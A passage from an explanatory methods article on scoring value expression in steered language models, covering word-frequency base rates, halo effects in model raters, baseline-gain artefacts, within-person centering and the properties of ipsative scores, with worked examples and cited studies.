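To separate these explanations, Fischer and colleagues predicted the ten counts from how common each value's words are in English and how highly people in nine countries rated the value. Together these explained about 60% of the differences. The standardised weight was 0.54 for word frequency and 0.63 for people's ratings. When the prompts contained only the names of the values, the weights were 0.62 and 0.19, so word frequency became the stronger predictor. With only ten values, neither result is precise,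 but the analysis shows why a count needs to be compared with a base rate before it can be used as evidence of priorities.

Comparing word counts with a base rate also corrects for length. Suppose words for achievement make up 2% of ordinary text. A 200-word answer should then contain four of them, so one with six has 1.5 times the expected number. If steering doubles the length to 400 words and the count to twelve, the ratio is still 1.5. Fischer and colleagues used raw counts without adjusting for length, though they limited every response to 300 tokens.

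This correction fails if steering makes the model use more value words of every kind per sentence, because all ten ratios then rise. One measure in the same study would avoid this problem. It is the intended value's share of all value words in the text, which stays the same if every count doubles. This share averaged 0.42 for the questionnaire prompts, compared with 0.10 if the words had been spread evenly over the ten values.

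Base rates do not show how a word is used in a sentence. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a blog post in which the words "friendly" and "goal" describe the author's deskmate, but the dictionary method counts them toward the author's values. The method also misses the author's pleasure at a teacher's praise, which expresses achievement without using any word on the list.

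An alternative method breaks a text into short statements and asks whether each one is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes that value. The score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition, averaged over the relevant statements. A sentence that mentions ambition to reject it therefore lowers the achievement score. Because the score is an average, extra sentences don't automatically raise it.

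On 200 test items, Ye and colleagues' model judged relevance correctly 90% of the time and support or opposition 91.5% of the time, but these items came from questionnaires and are much tidier than steered advice. Across 791 blogs, the new scores correlated only 0.04 to 0.09 with dictionary scores for the same broad groups of values. These correlations are so small that the two methods can hardly be measuring the same thing, although Ye and colleagues treat them as support for their method because most have the expected sign.

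### One impression, many ratings

A model rater captures the meaning of sentences better than a dictionary does, but its overall impression of an answer can affect all its ratings. Psychologists call this the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in human raters in 1920. If a warm and decisive answer makes a good impression, the rater may score it higher on benevolence, achievement and security.

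The best measurements of halo come from the marking of student essays. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 2,377 essays. Each model gave the Portuguese essays five sub-scores. The study measured halo as the correlation that remained between a model's sub-scores after statistically adjusting for essay quality and rater severity. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved the halo. The study found no credible evidence that the models showed more halo than trained people, so replacing a model rater with human readers would not necessarily solve the problem.

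The rater that Poole and Jahanbakhsh use scores all nineteen values in a single reply, the format most exposed to halo. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) bases its main results on scoring one criterion at a time. Using nineteen separate calls costs more, and the rater's impression of the text can still affect every score, but it prevents the rating for benevolence from influencing the rating for achievement.

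Style affects model raters too. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), Ghate, Liu and colleagues rewrote answers to be longer or shorter, more or less confident, warmer or colder, and easier or harder to read. Six models then chose between pairs of answers. When the models had no information about the user, most preferred the longer answer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the shorter one. When one answer matched a user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points.

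Choosing an answer for a user is a different task from rating how strongly the answer expresses achievement, so these figures don't measure how much style inflates value scores. To measure that with the same design, a researcher could have another model rewrite the unsteered answers in the style of the steered ones without changing the recommendation. If the ratings for all values rose, style would account for that much of the general rise.

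### Safeguards in rating

Poole and Jahanbakhsh instruct their rater to judge only the recommendation, the actions and the reasoning, and to give no credit for naming a value. For example, the phrase "this supports benevolence" gets no credit unless the answer recommends helping or caring for someone. A text that names a value without recommending anything that reflects it should usually get a 1 or 2. The researchers also tell the model that writes the advice not to mention value labels.

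Han and colleagues similarly instruct their rater to look at intentions and behaviour rather than keywords when comparing steered and unsteered answers to dilemmas.

These rules address a real weakness, but they are easier to apply to "achievement" than to "growth", "excellence" or "goals". A rater can't ignore those words, because they may be part of a real recommendation. Neither group's human validation compares ratings with and without the rule. A direct test would be to add a sentence naming all nineteen values to some answers and check whether the scores change.

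Both groups did test whether the rater as a whole agrees with people. In the study by Han and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini agreed with three human annotators on 91.5% of 300 items. Poole and Jahanbakhsh collected 3,060 human ratings of value expression, which correlated 0.48 with their rater's.

However, a correlation can't detect a general rise. If the rater scored every steered answer half a point too high on every value, the correlation within the steered answers would not change. In Sunkavalli's study of essay marking, the twelve models had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000. For value ratings, it is more useful to check whether the gap between the rater's mean and the human mean is the same before and after steering.

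Poole and Jahanbakhsh had people check only unsteered answers and answers steered by a prompt. They left out fine-tuned models so that readers would not respond to differences in style. They argue that the rater's agreement with people on the prompted answers is a lower bound, because the stronger methods express the values more clearly. The values may be clearer, but fine-tuning also changes style, and a rater that gives higher scores for style could agree less with people on the fine-tuned answers.

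Two other safeguards are common sense but have little direct evidence. Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked for answers of two to four sentences in every condition, which limits differences in length but doesn't eliminate them. In their study of logical quality, they also hid from human readers which method had produced each answer. This keeps readers from expecting a steered answer to score high, but it doesn't prevent the halo effect, which can arise from the text alone.

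Researchers should also use the same version of the rater throughout. In all five of Sunkavalli's comparisons between versions of a model, the newer version was measurably harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. If the rater is updated after a team scores its baseline but before it scores its steered answers, the update could raise every value score. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts. Averaging repeated ratings from one version would not have helped, because averaging doesn't reduce bias.

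### Ceilings and the baseline problem

Han and colleagues report that, across several models, values that scored higher before steering tended to gain less on the questionnaire. The correlation between initial score and gain was −0.66 for the intrinsic vectors and −0.74 for the prompted ones. They conclude that values such as benevolence start near the top of the scale and have little room to rise.

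A ceiling would produce this pattern, but so would the way the gain is calculated. The gain is the steered score minus the baseline, so a baseline that is high by chance makes the gain smaller. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* (Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini, 2022) illustrates this with "before" and "after" scores drawn at random, independently of each other, for 50 imaginary people. The correlation between baseline and gain was −0.67, and over many such samples it would approach −0.71.

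*Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on recovery after stroke, gives the general formula. If ρ is the correlation between the scores before and after, and *k* is the standard deviation after divided by the standard deviation before, the correlation between baseline and gain is

*r* = (*k*ρ − 1) / √(1 + *k*² − 2*k*ρ)

The table applies it to three invented cases. The last column shows the statistician Oldham's remedy, which correlates the gain with the average of the two scores instead of the baseline.

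| Case | *k* | ρ | Baseline and gain | Average and gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores before and after are unrelated | 1 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| A ceiling squeezes the scores together | 0.75 | 0.9 | −0.71 | −0.56 |
| Every score rises about equally, with some noise | 1 | 0.9 | −0.22 | 0 |

The correlation between baseline and gain is the same in the first two cases, so a correlation of about −0.7 can't establish a ceiling. Oldham's method distinguishes the two cases, but Lega and colleagues warn that it can mislead if measurement error is larger in one condition than in the other.

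Error in the baseline has a similar effect. In another of their examples, a true correlation of almost zero appears as −0.39 when 40% of the variation in baseline scores is error. For a language model, such error could come from the wording of the prompt. Han and colleagues reduce this error by averaging over three wordings.

Medical researchers have been misled in this way. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, many trials of blood pressure drugs appeared to show that the drugs worked better in patients with very high pressure, but the relationship disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

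Han and colleagues report better evidence for a ceiling elsewhere in their paper. In a test with slightly stronger steering than their main experiments, the prompted vectors raised Qwen2.5 7B's mean questionnaire score from 2.92 to 5.76. The maximum is 6, so most values must have finished close to it, and the ones that started lowest must have gained most. For Llama 3.1 8B the mean reached only 5.12, so other explanations are more plausible there.

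A ceiling can also make a general rise look like a change in priorities. Suppose benevolence starts at 5.4 and achievement at 4.0, and steering would raise both by 1.5 points if the scale didn't end at 6.0. Achievement reaches 5.5, but benevolence stops at 6.0. The gap shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.5, so achievement seems to have become almost as high a priority as benevolence, even though steering pushed both equally.

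## Subtracting the profile mean

Within-person centering subtracts the profile mean, the average of all the ratings in a profile, from each score. Habits of agreement, steering vectors, emphatic wording and lenient raters can all raise every value score, and researchers often can't tell which of them did. Centering removes the shared part of the rise whatever its cause. It is common in research on human values, but psychologists disagree about whether the profile mean contains only response style.

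### The formula and the reason for it

For a profile with scores *x* on *K* values, the profile mean *M* and the centered score *c* on value *v* are

*M* = (sum of the *K* scores) / *K*

*c*ᵥ = *x*ᵥ − *M*

If steering adds 0.8 to every score, it also adds 0.8 to *M*, so the centered scores don't change. A steering study needs separate means for the unsteered and steered models.

In the invented example with models A and B, the raw score for Achievement rose by 1.0 in both. The profile mean rose from 3.5 to 4.35 in model A, but only to 3.73 in model B. The centered score for Achievement therefore rose from 0 to 0.15 in model A and to 0.78 in model B.

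Schwartz recommends correcting for the mean because he thinks trade-offs between values guide behaviour. His example is going to church. Someone who rates all the values involved 5 has no clearer reason to go than someone who rates them all 3. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) adds that ratings measure absolute importance and rankings measure relative importance. Researchers can derive priorities from ratings, which he considers usually desirable.

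GESIS, a German institute that documents survey scales, recommends centered scores for comparing the priorities of people or groups and for correlating a value with something else. It recommends raw scores for studying how the values relate to one another, for checking whether the items for one value are consistent, and for regressions with several values as predictors, because in its view these analyses already correct for differences in scale use. A steering study that tests whether priorities changed compares two profiles, so centering applies.

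### Which ratings to average

GESIS subtracts the mean of all items, not the mean of the value scores. In the 21-item questionnaire that it documents, universalism has three items and every other value has two, so universalism counts for more in the item mean. The difference between the two means is

item mean − value mean = (universalism score − value mean) / 21

If universalism is one point above the average value, the mean across items and the mean across values differ by only 0.05. In the 57-item PVQ, each of the nineteen values has three items, so the two means are identical. The choice of mean matters more for questionnaires with very unequal numbers of items per value, and researchers should at least calculate it the same way before and after steering.

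Subtracting any mean also spreads errors, because a mistake in one rating changes the centered scores of all the other values. One example is in *R/ess_values.R*, a script by the researcher Maksim Rudnev for scoring the 21-item questionnaire. The survey codes "very much like me" as 1 and "not like me at all" as 6, so the script first reverses the answers, but the version documented in November 2024 turns a 5 ("not like me") into a 3 instead of a 2. If a respondent gave that answer to seven of the 21 items, the profile mean would be 0.33 too high, and the centered scores of values with none of those answers would be 0.33 too low.

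The profile mean also includes the target value. If steering raises only the target, by one point, the mean of ten values rises by 0.1 and the centered gain is 0.9. To avoid subtracting part of the effect from itself, a researcher can use *R*, the mean of the other *K* − 1 values. With *x*ₜ as the target's score, the two versions are related as follows:

*M* = [*x*ₜ + (*K* − 1)*R*] / *K*

*x*ₜ − *M* = (*x*ₜ − *R*)(*K* − 1) / *K*

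*x*ₜ − *R* = (*x*ₜ − *M*) × *K* / (*K* − 1)

Leaving out the target therefore multiplies its centered score by *K*/(*K* − 1). This factor is 1.33 for four values, 1.11 for ten and 1.06 for nineteen. It is the same before and after steering, so it can't turn a loss into a gain, reverse the order of two steering methods or change the result of a significance test. But leaving out the target makes scores easier to compare between studies with different numbers of values, and easier to interpret. In model B, for example, *x*ₜ − *R* rose by 1.03 because Achievement gained 1.0 while the other values lost 0.03 on average.

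### Covariates and division by the spread

According to Schwartz, the most frequent correction is not subtraction but a regression with the profile mean as a covariate, an additional predictor. In a steering study, the regression would estimate how much the target score usually rises when the profile mean rises by one point. If we call this slope *b*, the corrected gain is

(change in *x*ₜ) − *b* × (change in *M*)

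Centering fixes *b* at 1. If a regression on many answers instead gives *b* = 0.6, Model A's corrected gain is 0.49, more than three times the centered gain. This is right only if the slope also describes the rise that steering causes. The slope may not describe that rise if, for example, *b* comes from differences in length between ordinary answers and the steered rise comes from a lenient rater.

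Some researchers also divide the centered scores by their standard deviation within the profile, which removes the effect of extreme responding. In the earlier table of response styles, the extreme responder's centered scores are 1.4 times as far from zero as those of the respondent with no response style, so dividing each profile by its standard deviation makes the two identical.

Schwartz advises against this division. It multiplies the effect of errors in individual answers, and it removes differences in spread that he considers real, since some people distinguish more sharply between their values than others do. The problem is worst in flat profiles. If three of four values score 5.0 and the target scores 5.2, the target's standardized score is 1.73. It would be the same if the target scored 5.01 or 6.0, so the standardized score does not reflect the size of the difference.

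The table shows the gain on Achievement in the invented example under each correction.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Minus the profile mean | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Minus the mean of the other values | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Profile mean as a covariate, with *b* = 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Centered and divided by the spread (in standard deviations) | 0.16 | 0.80 |

All four corrections favour model B, but they disagree about how much model A gained.

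### Is the profile mean only style?

All of these corrections treat the general level as a nuisance. If Borg and Bardi are right that it partly reflects how strongly values guide a person, correcting for it also removes information, possibly a lot. In six samples, they correlated people's profile means with the first principal component of their ratings, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between people. The correlations were between 0.978 and 0.995, so centering removes almost exactly this component, which accounted for 27% to 46% of the variance.

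To test whether the mean is meaningful, they used a survey of 54,673 people in 29 countries. They expected value-guided people to report higher well-being, because a sense of meaning in life may depend on having strong guiding principles. They expected the mean to matter less for specific behaviours, such as attending religious services. The table gives each outcome's correlation with the profile mean and with one example value, self-direction.

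| Outcome | Profile mean | Self-direction, raw | Self-direction, centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of direction in life | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Optimistic about the future | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Positive about oneself | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Had a lot of energy last week | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| General health | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Meets friends often | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Religious | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
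| Attends religious services | 0.07 | −0.06 | −0.13 |

The profile mean predicted well-being better than it predicted the specific behaviours. It also predicted most of the well-being items about as well as self-direction did, and centering roughly halved the correlations for self-direction. Using the mean as a covariate had nearly the same effect. For example, the correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction fell to 0.12 with the covariate and to 0.11 with centering.

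But response style could produce some of these correlations. The items on optimism and on feeling positive about oneself use an agreement scale, so an acquiescent person would score high on them as well as on the values. The other three well-being items use different scales, such as "very bad" to "very good". Their correlations with the profile mean are lower but still positive, averaging 0.18 compared with 0.23, so acquiescence alone can't explain the result.

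A wish to look good might explain more of it, since all five items have a flattering answer. Schwartz cites evidence against this from Finland and Israel, where people's tendency to present themselves as having socially admired qualities was unrelated to how important they rated values in general. Even the highest correlation, 0.24, corresponds to only about 6% of the variance, so both style and substance could account for much of the rest.

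Other findings suggest that a person's mean is often mostly style. Borg and Bardi cite work on personality questionnaires by Rammstedt, Goldberg and Borg, who studied people with little formal education. The expected five personality factors did not appear in these people's raw ratings, but appeared very clearly after the researchers subtracted each person's mean. Borg and Bardi also found that centered value ratings fit a perfect circle better than raw ratings in all six samples. This better fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because centering lowers the correlations between values whatever the mean contains.

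Centering can also change what a correlation measures. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis in which the importance of power correlated −0.25 with agreeableness in studies using raw ratings and −0.57 in studies using centered ones. Agreeable people rate power somewhat lower than other people do. They also rate it much lower than their own other values, which is the comparison that describes their priorities.

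### When centering helps and when it hurts

Rudnev (2020), in *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, reviewed how researchers have interpreted the common part of value ratings. Some treat it as a nuisance to remove when turning ratings into preferences. Others consider it a response style, social desirability or a person's overall level of motivation. Rudnev found no proof that any one of these is the only cause. They can occur together, and they partly overlap with the content of the values.

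Rudnev then simulated ratings with known true scores. Centering tended to increase bias when the specific values correlated positively with one another or with the common factor. Raw scores were biased when the common factor varied a lot compared with the specific values, and when the values correlated negatively with one another. The journal version, *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values* (Rudnev, 2021), reports that centering gave more accurate scores whenever the data contained a common factor, except when the values were consistently and positively correlated. Rudnev concludes that no general advice is possible.

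A simple model shows where these conditions come from. Suppose that each rating is the sum of *p*, the real strength of that value, and *g*, a common component that is the same for all of a person's values. As a measure of *p*, the raw score is wrong by *g*. Centering removes *g* but also subtracts the average of the person's real strengths, so the centered score is wrong by that average. If every value has variance σ² and the average correlation between values is ρ, centering gives the smaller error when

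variance of *g* > σ² × [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*

With ten uncorrelated values, centering is better once the variance of *g* exceeds 10% of the variance of a single value. The threshold rises to 37% if the values correlate 0.3 on average, and to 64% if they correlate 0.6. It rises because, when people who care more about one value also care more about the others, their average reflects much of what they actually value, and subtracting it removes more of that information.

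This calculation assumes that the researcher wants to measure a value's absolute strength. If the question is about the value's priority relative to others, the average strength should be removed, and the centered score is correct in this model whatever the correlations are. Centering is therefore riskier for claims about value expression than for claims about value priority. For example, a team that promises only more ambitious text could mislead readers by reporting only centered scores, because real increases in the other values would reduce the reported gain.

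The model also assumes that *g* raises every value equally. If it doesn't, centering removes only part of the bias. Suppose a rater in the invented example likes confident prose and adds 1.2 points to Achievement but only 0.7 to each of the other three values. The profile mean rises by 0.83, and Achievement's centered score rises by 0.38 although its priority hasn't changed. A ceiling on the rating scale has a similar effect.

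### Two explanations for the same ratings

To apply Rudnev's conditions, a researcher would have to know how strongly the real values correlate. The researcher can't work this out from the ratings, because a common component also raises their correlations. GESIS analysed the answers of almost 3,000 Germans without centering and found that 36 of the 45 correlations between the ten values were positive. Even achievement and benevolence, which are on opposite sides of the circle, correlated 0.28. Germans who care about success may also care more about the people close to them, or some Germans may simply give higher ratings.

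Steering studies have the same problem. If Δ means the change from before to after steering, then

Δ*x*ᵥ = Δ*p*ᵥ + Δ*g*

where Δ*p* is the change in how strongly the model emphasises a value and Δ*g* is the change in how high all ratings are. As with importance and acquiescence on the PVQ, more questions of the same kind would not separate the two terms.

In model A, the rise of 0.8 shared by all four values could mean that everything matters more to the model, that the model rates everything higher regardless of how much it matters, or some of each. Only the differences between values are certain, because Δ*g* cancels when we subtract one value's change from another's. Under every explanation, achievement rose 0.2 points more than each of the other three values. A centered score uses only these differences, so it can support a claim about priorities even if the cause of the general rise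 is unknown.

Finding the cause of a general rise in the value ratings requires other evidence, such as the model's agreement with unrelated statements or human ratings of the same answers. But if human readers also see the rise, they may be responding to confident wording.

Researchers could check whether steering changed the substance of a model's advice or only its wording by asking about cases where serving a value takes extra time, such as driving an hour to keep a promise or checking a smoke alarm late at night. If the steered model gave all values more weight, it should recommend the extra effort more often for every value, whereas its recommendations would stay the same if it only wrote more emphatically. Unlike a choice between two values, this test can detect a general increase because each case sets a single value against inconvenience.

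The equivalent for people would be records of what they do. Schwartz lists voting, consumer purchases and the choice of a university subject among the behaviours that value priorities predict. Borg and Bardi's outcomes are all self-reported, so their hypothesis would be more convincing if records, or people who know the respondents, also showed that people whose profile means are high act on their values more often.

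### Two levels of centering in a study of ten models

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of mean to subtract matters. They studied ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They chose twelve pairs of conflicting values, such as achievement and benevolence, from Schwartz's circle and wrote three scenarios for each pair. In one scenario, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse and would lose the record by stopping to help.

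GPT-4o turned each scenario into several detailed versions, and each model answered 1,440 questions in all. Some questions asked what the people involved should do. Others gave the model a persona on one side of the conflict, required an immediate choice under pressure, or invited praise or criticism of a value. GPT-4o then rated each answer from 1 to 6 on the two values in conflict, but not on the other eight. This produced 2,880 ratings per model.

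The researchers centered these ratings at two levels. They first subtracted the mean of each model's 2,880 ratings from each rating, then averaged the results for each value in each condition to get a score *S*. Then, within each condition, they subtracted the mean of the ten *S* scores from each score.

The first level removes differences between models, for example if the rater scores one model's prose higher throughout. It does nothing about a rise that a prompt causes. If *m* is the model's overall mean, the difference between a steered and a neutral score is

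(steered − *m*) − (neutral − *m*) = steered − neutral

The constant cancels in any comparison of two prompts given to the same model. It also cancels at the second level, because subtracting the same number from all ten scores lowers their mean by that number. Results that use the second level are therefore the same whether or not the constant is subtracted first.

Zhang and colleagues used the second level to compare the models' answers in the conflicts with their profiles on the 40-item PVQ. Tradition rose by 0.78 on average and benevolence by 0.64, both in all ten models. Conformity fell by 0.99 and power by 0.38, each in nine models. Under pressure, security rose by 0.58 and hedonism fell by 0.47 compared with the ordinary conflicts, both in all ten models. An equal rise in all ten values could not have produced these shifts, although an urgent prompt may well make every answer more emphatic.

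Zhang and colleagues used only the first level for the personas. Each value had a "Pro" score from answers in which the persona supported it, a neutral score from answers without a persona, and a "Con" score from answers in which the persona supported the opposing value. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the Pro score was highest and the Con score lowest. The table gives averages over the ten models, calculated from the scores Zhang and colleagues report for each.

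| Value | Pro | Neutral | Con |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.34 | −1.69 | −1.86 |
| Achievement | 1.40 | −0.66 | −1.05 |
| Benevolence | 2.29 | 2.07 | −0.59 |
| Universalism | 1.97 | 1.90 | −0.82 |
| Mean of all ten values | 1.68 | 0.44 | −0.78 |

The Pro scores alone can't rule out a general rise, because the first level of centering can't remove one. But if taking on any persona raised scores on everything, the Con scores would rise too, and many would probably exceed the neutral scores. Instead, the Con scores are lower than the neutral scores on average for every value. The mean of the Pro and Con scores is 0.45, almost the same as the neutral mean of 0.44, so the personas shifted ratings between the two sides without raising their overall level.

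The 93 orderings are not independent successes, because the same answer supplies a Pro score for one value and a Con score for its opponent. They are also limited as evidence because some scores had little room to move on the scale. Universalism was already so high in the neutral condition that support from a persona added only 0.08 on average, and it accounts for four of the seven exceptions. Power was so low that opposition reduced it by only 0.17. And since the rater scored only the two values in conflict, a persona that argued for achievement could have raised security or self-direction undetected.

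The second level of centering would not have improved the persona test. Every value is the target in its own Pro score, so subtracting the mean of the ten Pro scores would remove most of the effect of the personas. Subtracting the mean of the two ratings within each answer would work better, because it would remove anything that raised both ratings equally and keep half the difference between them.

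Zhang and colleagues also told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone governed by a single supreme principle, and named one of the ten values. They compared the value's rank within the model's profile with and without the instruction. Ranks need no centering, because adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged. The named value came first in all 20 cases. In two cases, it already ranked first without the instruction (security for GPT-5.2 and universalism for Qwen3-Max). But for GPT-5.2, achievement rose from seventh place, power from ninth and hedonism from tenth.

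## What scores that sum to a constant can and cannot show

Centered scores always sum to zero, so a model's scores can't rise on all ten values at once. When the score on one value rises, the score on at least one other must fall, even if steering didn't affect how the model expresses that other value. Psychologists call scores with a fixed total ipsative, and they worked out the consequences decades ago. Several of these change how we should read a steering result.

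### Ipsative and normative scores

Raymond Cattell proposed the term "ipsative" in 1944. Clemans's *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures* (1966) repeats his distinction between three kinds of score. A raw score depends on neither the person's other scores nor other people's scores. A normative score depends on other people's scores, as a percentile does, though psychologists now use the word for any score they can compare between people. An ipsative score depends on the same person's other scores.

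Clemans also defines ipsative scores mathematically, as scores that sum to the same total for everyone. Centering makes the total zero. Dividing 100 points among ten values makes it 100, and ranking the values from 1 to 10 makes it 55.

The Study of Values by Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon (1931), one of the oldest values tests, produces scores that sum to a constant. Allport and Vernon warned in the manual that an apathetic person's highest value may be weaker than the lowest value of someone "in whom all values are prominent and dynamic".

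### Why other values fall when one rises

Suppose steering raises the target by *d* points and leaves the other *K* − 1 values alone. The profile mean rises by *d*/*K*, so after centering

change in target = *d*(*K* − 1)/*K*

change in each other value = −*d*/*K*

The table gives the results for a rise of one point. The last column gives the average correlation between centered scores when all values vary equally.

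| Number of values | Target | Each other value | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| 10 | +0.90 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| 19 | +0.95 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

The correlations are negative for the same reason. The sum of the centered scores never varies, so its covariance with any one of them is zero:

variance of *c*ᵥ + sum of its covariances with the other scores = 0

If all the variances are equal, dividing by the variance shows that each value's correlations with the other *K* − 1 values sum to −1, so they average −1/(*K* − 1).

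Clemans proved that if *K* raw scores have equal variances and all correlate equally with one another, centering makes every correlation exactly −1/(*K* − 1), whether the raw correlation was 0 or 0.6. In real data the raw correlations differ, but centering still lowers them. Clemans analysed six ability tests taken by 129 students at the University of Washington. Fourteen of the fifteen correlations between the standardized scores were positive, but after the conversion to ipsative scores, eleven were negative. The correlation between the mathematics test and a test of quantitative reasoning fell from 0.60 to 0.03.

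Centering tends to lower the correlations between values, so a negative correlation between two centered values is weak evidence that they conflict. Achievement and benevolence correlated positively in the German ratings before centering, and a negative correlation after centering would not show that Germans find them hard to combine. The order of the values around Schwartz's circle is more reliable evidence of how they relate. If all raw correlations were equal, centering would lower them equally and no circle would appear, so a circle has to come from differences among the raw correlations.

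### How large a fall counts as evidence

The changes in centered scores also sum to zero. If the target's centered score rises by *G*, the centered scores of the other values must fall by *G*/(*K* − 1) on average. A fall of that size in an opposing value is arithmetic. To see what remains, we add it back:

Δ*c*ᵥ + *G*/(*K* − 1) = Δ*x*ᵥ − average raw change of all the non-target values

In model B from the invented example, the centered score for Benevolence falls by 0.33, but only 0.07 of that could reflect the conflict with Achievement that the theory predicts. Achievement's centered score rises by 0.78, and because the four centered scores sum to zero, the other three must fall by an average of 0.26. In model A, Benevolence's centered score falls by 0.05 although its raw score rises by 0.8, and the constant sum accounts for the whole fall.

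The remainder must also be larger than the measurement error. Suppose there are ten values, each raw change has a standard error of 0.1, and the errors are independent. The standard error of the remainder is 0.1 × √(8/9), or 0.094. If the target's centered gain is 0.9, an opposing value's centered score must fall by more than about 0.28 to count as evidence at the usual 5% level. Of that, 0.10 is the fall expected because the scores sum to a constant, and 0.18 allows for measurement error. A team that tests several opposing values needs a stricter limit. Errors are rarely independent when one rater scores all the values, so it is better to calculate the remainder for each prompt and estimate its standard error from the variation between prompts.

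A value that passes this test has fallen relative to the other non-target values. The model may still express it as strongly as before, and only the raw score can show whether it does.

### A study that reports both kinds of score

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, faced the same scoring problem when studying people's values instead of a model's. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where one's partner does not want to live. After each dilemma, the participants answered a different third of the 57-item PVQ, one item for each of the nineteen values.

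Only the second task involved AI. Three groups of fifty discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers prompted the chatbot to help people think without recommending an action or promoting any values. The control group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

The researchers subtracted each person's mean over all nineteen items. They then averaged the scores into Schwartz's four broad groups: Openness to Change (OC), Self-Enhancement (SE), Conservation (CO) and Self-Transcendence (ST). Self-Enhancement covers achievement and power, while Self-Transcendence covers benevolence and universalism. Their main outcome compares values that serve personal interests with values that concern relations with others:

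personal focus = (4 OC + 3 SE)/7 − (5 CO + 5 ST)/10

After the conversations, personal focus had risen more than in the control group, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. After the third task, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences from the control group were close to zero.

Making the scores sum to zero does not affect this result. The formula is a difference between two averages, so the profile mean cancels and raw scores would have given the same number. But the difference can't show which average changed. People may have come to care more about their own success, less about others, or both.

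Relative to the control group, centered Self-Enhancement rose by 0.54 to 0.59 and centered Self-Transcendence fell. These scores alone cannot show whether talking to a chatbot makes people care less about others, because a centered score can fall when only the profile mean has risen. Rahman and colleagues therefore also report that raw Self-Transcendence changed by only −0.01 to −0.20, while the profile mean rose by 0.07 to 0.26. They conclude that participants did not report a comparable decline in concern for others. Still, a change of −0.20 is about half the average shift in personal focus, so concern for others may have weakened somewhat in at least one group.

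The profile mean could have risen without any change in how people used the scale. Three of the nineteen items measure Self-Enhancement, so a raw rise of 0.7 in those three would lift the mean by 0.11 even if no other answer changed.

The study describes the shift as a rotation around the value circle, which helps to show whether Self-Transcendence fell by more than arithmetic requires. In every conversation group, rotation accounted for at least 99% of the change in the four group scores. Part of that share is expected because the scores sum to a constant. Four changes that sum to zero have three independent components, two of which count as rotation, so rotation would account for 67% of the change on average if the changes were random. It would also account for 67% if Self-Enhancement alone rose and the other three scores fell equally to keep the sum constant.

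The figures for ChatGPT (an amplitude of 0.41 at an angle of 300°) imply the following changes, apart from a small remainder:

| Group of values | Centered change |
|---|---|
| Self-Enhancement | +0.36 |
| Openness to Change | +0.21 |
| Conservation | −0.21 |
| Self-Transcendence | −0.36 |

Self-Transcendence fell by 0.24 more than the average of the three groups other than Self-Enhancement. That is twice the mechanical fall of 0.12, so Self-Transcendence lost priority even though people rated it almost as highly as before. The raw and centered scores are consistent if we read raw scores as value expression and centered scores as value priority.

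Raw scores also helped interpret the finding that, between the start and the third task, people's centered profiles became more alike in the conversation groups relative to the control group. Centered scores can't show whether this involved weaker endorsement of values overall. The researchers found a similar contraction with raw scores (−0.29, compared with −0.35 for centered scores). The variation in people's profile means had not changed, so the contraction was in how sharply people distinguished between their own values.

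### Comparing one model with another

Models A and B both have a raw score of 4.5 for Achievement, but their centered scores are 0.15 and 0.78. Achievement has a higher priority in model B, but it would be wrong to say that model B expresses it more strongly, because the gap between the centered scores comes entirely from the other three values.

Centering can reverse the order of two respondents on a measure. In an invented example by Clemans, one student scores 600 on an entrance examination and another scores 500. After Clemans standardizes four measures and makes them ipsative, the first student has 23.5 on the examination and the second has 29.2. The first student did even better on two other measures, so the examination looks like a relative weakness.

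In the same example, all ten students have the same score on one measure. In ipsative form, that measure varies more than any other, from 14.5 to 35.0, because it now reflects differences in the students' averages. Likewise, if ten models all scored 4.0 on tradition but had different profile means, centering their scores would make them appear to disagree about tradition.

*Traditional scores versus IRT estimates on forced-choice tests* cites critics, such as Closs and Johnson, who reject ipsative scores for selecting job applicants for these reasons. The scores can still be useful in counselling, which compares a person's traits with one another. Okada and colleagues avoided simple counts of their language models' choices for the same reasons, and used a statistical model to recover normative scores from those choices.

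Other researchers have found that ipsative and normative scores correlate, and a formula from Clemans shows when to expect this. If all raw scores have the same variance and correlate ρ with one another, the correlation between a raw score and its centered version is

*r* = √[(*K* − 1)(1 − ρ)/*K*]

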